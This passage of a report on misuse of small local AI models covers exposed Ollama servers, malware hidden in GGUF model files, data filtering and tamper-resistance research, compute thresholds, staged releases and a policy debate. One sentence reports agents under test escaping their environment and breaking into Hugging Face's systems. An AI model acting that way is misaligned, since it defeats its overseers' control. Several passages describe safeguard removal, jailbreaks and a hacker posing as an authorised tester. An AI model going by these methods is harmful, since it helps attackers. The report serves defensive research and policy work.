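Attackers can also use other people's local models. Ollama, a free program for running models at home, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries during a 293-day search. China had the most, with a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

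Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Internet companies often change the addresses of home connections, so the total may count some computers more than once. In a separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 open servers, 1,500 of which answered at least one of two test questions.

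| What the SentinelLABS study found | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| On consumer and other fixed-line internet networks | 56% |
| Models of 8B to 14B, the most common size | 26% |
| Able to use software tools | 48% |
| Able to process images | 22% |
| Instructions that remove safeguards | at least 0.1% (201 servers) |

The most common models belonged to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, all old by late 2026. Of the quantized formats the researchers saw, 72% used 4 bits, as expected on home hardware. The estimated home share depends on the classification method. Another method in the same study put only 32% on telecom and residential networks, and 32% with the largest cloud companies.

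The scan shows what people run, but the vast majority of the owners are probably hobbyists and businesses that left their servers open by mistake. Even the 201 servers with safeguards removed may belong to people who write adult fiction or test security. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could use open servers to write spam and phishing emails at the owners' expense, but it didn't measure how often they do.

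There is some evidence of actual abuse. In a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, criminals searched for open Ollama servers and similar systems, checked that they worked, and sold access to them, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. This shows that stolen access has buyers, but not how they use it. The German trial showed that a 14B model is enough for personalised phishing, so access to even a modest home server could be useful to a fraudster, who would not need a graphics card or an account with an AI company.

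### Attacks on people who run local models

People who download models can become victims themselves. In November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model collections on Hugging Face had found five malicious ones. In the main campaign, attackers hid a remote-access program at the end of model files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses. They later altered the files so that the model would show users a command that unpacked the program.

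The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads. A download doesn't infect a computer unless the user runs the command, and some of the downloads were probably automated. With five malicious collections in over three million, the risk from a randomly chosen model is small, although one popular malicious file could do a lot of damage.

### Little use or poor visibility?

The small number of sightings could mean that attackers rarely use local models, or that they use them without anyone noticing. A simple formula shows why the reports can't settle this:

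local share of reported cases = L × a ÷ (L × a + H × b)

Counts of reported cases don't show how common local models are among attackers, because investigators may identify local and hosted use at different rates. If 50 attackers use local models and 950 use hosted ones, and investigators identify 10% of each group, they report 5 local cases and 95 hosted ones. If 500 attackers use each kind, but investigators identify 1% of the local users and 20% of the hosted ones, they report 5 local cases and 100 hosted ones. The reports are almost the same, though ten times as many attackers use local models in the second example.

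Attackers have good reasons to prefer hosted models. The best ones are far ahead of local models on long tasks and factual recall, and attackers can use them without buying expensive hardware. Attackers with stolen API keys can even use them for free. The safeguards on hosted models don't work well enough to drive attackers away, as the Cisco logs show. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly deploying teams of autonomous agents, which also favours the strongest models.

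But hosted models can also expose attackers. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and this helped Google disrupt its campaign. An attacker who learns from such mistakes has a strong reason to move to a local model. AI companies' reports would not cover that use, so they are least likely to include the most careful attackers.

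The answer probably depends on when the attacker uses the model. Malware that uses a model while running must contain the model or a way to reach one, and analysts who obtain the malware can look for it. This is how ESET recognised gpt-oss-20b in PromptLock. Of the six other families described above that use a model at runtime, five call hosted services and QUIETVAULT uses whatever tools it finds. Malware with local models is likely rare, because analysts would probably have caught some by now if it were common.

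The use of local models is much harder to detect when attackers are preparing an attack, for example by writing phishing emails, editing malware or looking for software flaws. The victim receives only the finished emails or code, which usually don't show where the model ran. The lack of sightings is therefore very weak evidence that attackers aren't using local models this way.

Fraud totals and surveys can't show how often attackers use small local models. A person who loses money to a convincing email doesn't know which model wrote it, or whether any model did. A rise in losses could come from better AI, but also from more fraudsters, more online payments or more victims reporting the crime. A company that reports an "AI-powered" attack in a survey is usually guessing from the quality of the writing.

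### What would settle the question

Computers seized from criminals would provide the best evidence of how often they use local models. Police could record whether each computer contains model files and logs of requests to the models. If they found no sign of a local model on 100 computers, the share of criminals' computers with one would probably be below 3%, because at 3% a sample of 100 would include at least one such computer about 95% of the time. This assumes that the seized computers are typical, which they may not be, because careless criminals are more likely to get caught.

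Researchers could also set up decoy Ollama servers and record what strangers ask them to do. A steady stream of requests for phishing emails would provide measured evidence for SentinelLABS's warning, but only about stolen access to other people's models. Systematic searches of malware collections would help find programs that use a model while running. Cisco has released a free tool called CAIRN for this purpose, according to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026).

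Another way to test whether attackers depend on hosted models would be to see what happens after a major provider greatly improves its safeguards and bans far more accounts. If attackers do depend on hosted models, AI-written malware and personalised phishing should become less common for a while, or the attackers should turn up at other providers. If neither happens, many of them have probably moved to models that no company can monitor. Investigators would have to measure AI-written attacks before and after the change using data from victims, instead of counting banned accounts.

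## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Nobody can switch off a model that is already on someone else's computer. Before release, a developer can make the model less useful to attackers or decide not to publish it, and governments can set rules for developers and chip makers. After release, the remaining defence is making attacks fail, for example by fixing software or checking payments. Of these countermeasures, researchers have most thoroughly tested the safeguards built into models. The results suggest that these safeguards make misuse harder but rarely stop a determined attacker.

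### Refusals and filters

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that training. Some models refuse very little to begin with. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed", but found that they let the model help develop exploits.

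These results reflect one developer's choices, and GLM-5.2 is far too large for most home computers. Some smaller models are stricter. In Palisade's self-copying experiments, for example, the Qwen models refused the task in some runs.

Stricter refusals also hinder legitimate work, as SaferAI's unfinished test shows, and criminals can lie about their purpose. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 while claiming to run authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Uren argues that nobody can tell a crime from a security test without knowing the user's intent.

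Some developers also publish a separate filter that checks requests and answers, but the owner of a local model can leave it out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, says such filters still help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. They are also useful to companies that build products on open models and want to block inappropriate requests and answers.

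### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A program searched every document for terms typical of research on dangerous biology. The strong filter removed all documents with two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share of documents removed from that stage to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

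The test used multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well on general knowledge and common sense.

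To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still resisted relearning it. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards that developers add to a finished model.

This barrier is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per card per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The biology collection they used, together with related material, cost its makers over $200,000, and it was only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous text.

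Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. As the laboratory worm showed, software can easily supply a document that a model hasn't memorised. But if the document is easy to find, a person could read it directly, so the model may add little.

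### Later tests of filtering

Follow-up studies have mostly used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless parts of a text. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

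Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model to be bad at medicine. For every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. The first column of figures shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The other columns show how much worse it was than the unfiltered model at answering questions before the attack, measured by its loss on the right answers.

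| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Harm to medical answers | Harm to biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents plus suppression | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

With suppression, the attack took 20 times as long as it did with filtering alone, and the model's performance in biology suffered little extra damage. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the data used to train a model of this size. The filtered models also caught up far sooner than those in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because predicting medical text in general is easier than recalling particular facts. Estimates of how long a safeguard lasts therefore depend heavily on what the tester measures.

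The protection from filtering training data also depends on the attacker's skill. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that a better-prepared attacker could make a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model relearn the missing material about as fast as an unfiltered one. Their test was short and used only three runs per setting, but it casts serious doubt on the original result.

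Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that removing a whole field of science can work, but that removing a niche topic or trying to prevent toxic behaviour works poorly. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering is especially awkward for hacking because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. It can hardly prevent phishing or propaganda, since both rely on ordinary writing.

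For legitimate users, the main drawback of filtering the training data is that the model knows less about a useful subject. A student or doctor without internet access would notice this most. Developers also have to find the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters. This can work even if the developer has labelled only half of the harmful examples, but researchers have so far demonstrated it only in small models.

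### Why compute thresholds miss small models

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk". The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the European Commission can also designate models below it. Developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, even if they publish the weights.

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so the 6.9B models in *Deep Ignorance* needed:

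6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22

That is about 440 times below the EU's line. The table makes the same calculation for three other small models.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 4.1 trillion | 7.4 × 10^21 | 0.07% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9B | 0.55 trillion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
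| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.7 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 | 34% |

A 40B model would reach the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The largest small models may reach it if developers keep adding data, but a model small enough to run on a phone almost certainly won't. Some very large models also fall below it. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 33 billion per token, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations.

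Training compute is also a poor guide to what a small model can do. A distilled model learns from a teacher that may have used a thousand times as much compute, and training on a narrow task brought a 1B model close to GPT-5.5's performance at finding flawed files. Lowering the threshold enough to include 7B models would also cover many university projects, including *Deep Ignorance*.

### Revenue tests and chip controls

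New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, combined with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

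The law therefore covers rich companies that train the largest models. Smaller companies that meet the compute threshold still have to publish a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law does not cover a company that makes only small models, however much it earns. It also does not cover firms that only host or use other developers' models, or hobbyists who modify them. The law may cover Google because of its largest models, but a phone-sized Gemma would not count as a frontier model.

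An earlier version of the law came closer to covering small models. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, that version's definition of a frontier model also mentioned distillation, although the heavier duties applied only to developers with high computing costs. The amended definition relies on compute alone. This spares small developers the paperwork but leaves out distillation, an important way for them to acquire frontier abilities.

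American export controls limit which advanced chips companies can sell to certain countries. They can make it harder to train or serve a large model, but they do little to restrict small models, since anyone can download the weights and run them on a computer they already own. Puri notes that none of the MacBook chips in a comparison of consumer and data-centre hardware was restricted. Extending the controls to such chips would affect ordinary computer buyers, and limits on computing power can't separate misuse from legitimate work because both need similar amounts.

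### Testing before release

A developer that plans to publish a model should test what an attacker could modify it to do, as well as how it behaves at release. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two open-weight models that were already public, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. This supports the "marginal risk" argument that publishing another model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally good one. The argument's weakness is that small increases can add up, so the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the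 first even if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

A reassuring test result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. In July 2026, the American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 couldn't run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3, which came out a month later, built full exploits on the same benchmark.

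Testing a model before release delays legitimate users' access but otherwise affects them little. It is also fairly cheap for small models, since the retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost about as much as one or two video games. Anticipating what attackers will do is the hard part. The laboratory studies showed that a model can do much more with a well-designed program around it, and someone may write that program after the weights are public.

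### Releasing in stages

Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model if the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards. A yellow model should first go to vetted researchers, or run only on the developer's servers. The developer should hold back a red model until it passes a new evaluation.

Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners early access, as Axios reported. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early by noze's account. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example in their framework, but they don't say there what the partners found or fixed, and Z.ai helped write the framework. GLM-5.3 could still attack every version of Firefox that Epoch AI tested in September and October, which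 suggests that eleven days was not enough.

The delay inconvenienced users very little, and a longer one might have done more good. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, with no planned end date. This gives the companies lasting control but excludes people who need a private or offline model, as well as legitimate researchers who can't get approval.

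Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, which would prevent offline use, or tying it to particular hardware, which would require special chips. Encrypting the model so that users need the developer's help to run it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

### A window for defenders

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, its developer can let software companies use it first. Those companies can then fix the flaws, and their customers can install the updates, before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

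Defenders have four to seven months before large open-weight models match a new frontier capability, and probably longer before models that run on a gaming card do. An attacker who can rent servers doesn't need to wait for the smaller models. Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in exploit-building in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 made the same jump in August.

Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people install updates. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a fix every 30 days, about 6% are still vulnerable after four months. If each halving takes 90 days, about 40% are. AISI doesn't report how quickly organisations patch, so its argument shows only that they have an opportunity to patch in time.

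Other evidence is discouraging. WannaCry succeeded months after Microsoft had released a fix. Epoch AI's attacks during Firefox's patch gap showed that even a developer that fixes flaws promptly can be too slow. A lag of several months doesn't help with flaws in code written next week. For those flaws, developers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have started a project called Patch the Planet to help maintainers of open-source software. A good test of such projects would be to take the flaws that closed models find and measure how many computers still have them when an open-weight model can find them too.

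### Stopping the harm itself

Banks, email companies and DNA suppliers can block an attack without knowing which model the attacker used, so their defenses work equally well against local and hosted models. They also work against attackers who use no AI.

Payment checks reduce the profit from fraud. At the German trial's click rate of about 10%, a fraudster would take in 32 cents per target and spend 14 cents, according to Heiding and colleagues' formula. Banks would have to stop 56% of the payments to make the fraud unprofitable, or 92% at the 54% click rate in the smaller American trial.

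Fraud checks inconvenience honest customers when banks delay their payments by mistake. Suppose 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a check catches 60% of these while wrongly stopping one honest payment in a thousand. It would stop 60 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments. Banks can reduce the inconvenience by checking only unusual transfers, such as a large first payment to a new account.

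Email filters that look for suspicious wording are unlikely to catch many personalised messages, and the filter in the German trial missed almost all of them. Filters can also assess the sender. If they blocked each new $1 domain after five emails, instead of the 100 that Heiding and colleagues assume, the cost per target would rise from 14 cents to about 33 cents, just above the income per target at a 10% click rate. But this would also block email from many new businesses, and attackers could switch to hacked accounts, as the group behind LAMEHUG did.

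In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and can check who the customer is. Screening targets the step of getting materials, which the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could skip. Tse and colleagues list mandatory screening among the measures that make society more resilient, but cite no trial of how well it works. Its effectiveness would depend on nearly all suppliers taking part, and legitimate laboratories would sometimes wait longer for an order.

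### The case for restricting some releases

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The best argument for this is that a release can't be undone, whereas waiting when the danger is uncertain only delays the benefits by a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after the GLM-5.3 announcement that open models with such hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on its open competitors.

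The usual objection to restrictions is that they achieve little when similar models are already public or a developer in another country will soon publish one. This objection is strongest for fraud and propaganda, for which existing small models are already good enough, and weakest for a model that would be the first to offer a new dangerous ability. Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which worked on many kinds of request. But the developer of a closed model can at least fix such weaknesses.

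### The case for keeping weights open

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models protect people. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company's business depends on open models, but the argument has support beyond this example, since defenders value privacy and dependable tools as much as other users do.

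Open weights also let outsiders check safety claims. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result without needing the developer's cooperation because the models were public.

Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Vetted access could also give researchers and security firms many of the same benefits without releasing the weights to everyone. It would help a small clinic or a programmer in a poor country less, because they may never pass the vetting.

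### The case for adapting instead

Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". On this view, governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on securing public and private computer systems. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have also urged organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Better security would be useful even if the predictions about small models proved wrong.

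Uren may exaggerate how close that world is when he says the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with a local Qwen 3.6 model. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B often failed even against deliberately weak servers, which are much easier targets than real companies.

Critics can also reply that adaptation is slow and uneven. Large banks and browser makers can react within days, while schools and hospitals may use old software for years. Delaying the most dangerous releases would give slower institutions more time, so restriction and adaptation can work together. Relying on adaptation alone is also riskier for biological attacks than for fraud, because society can learn from many small thefts, but a single pandemic may do irreparable harm before society can adapt.
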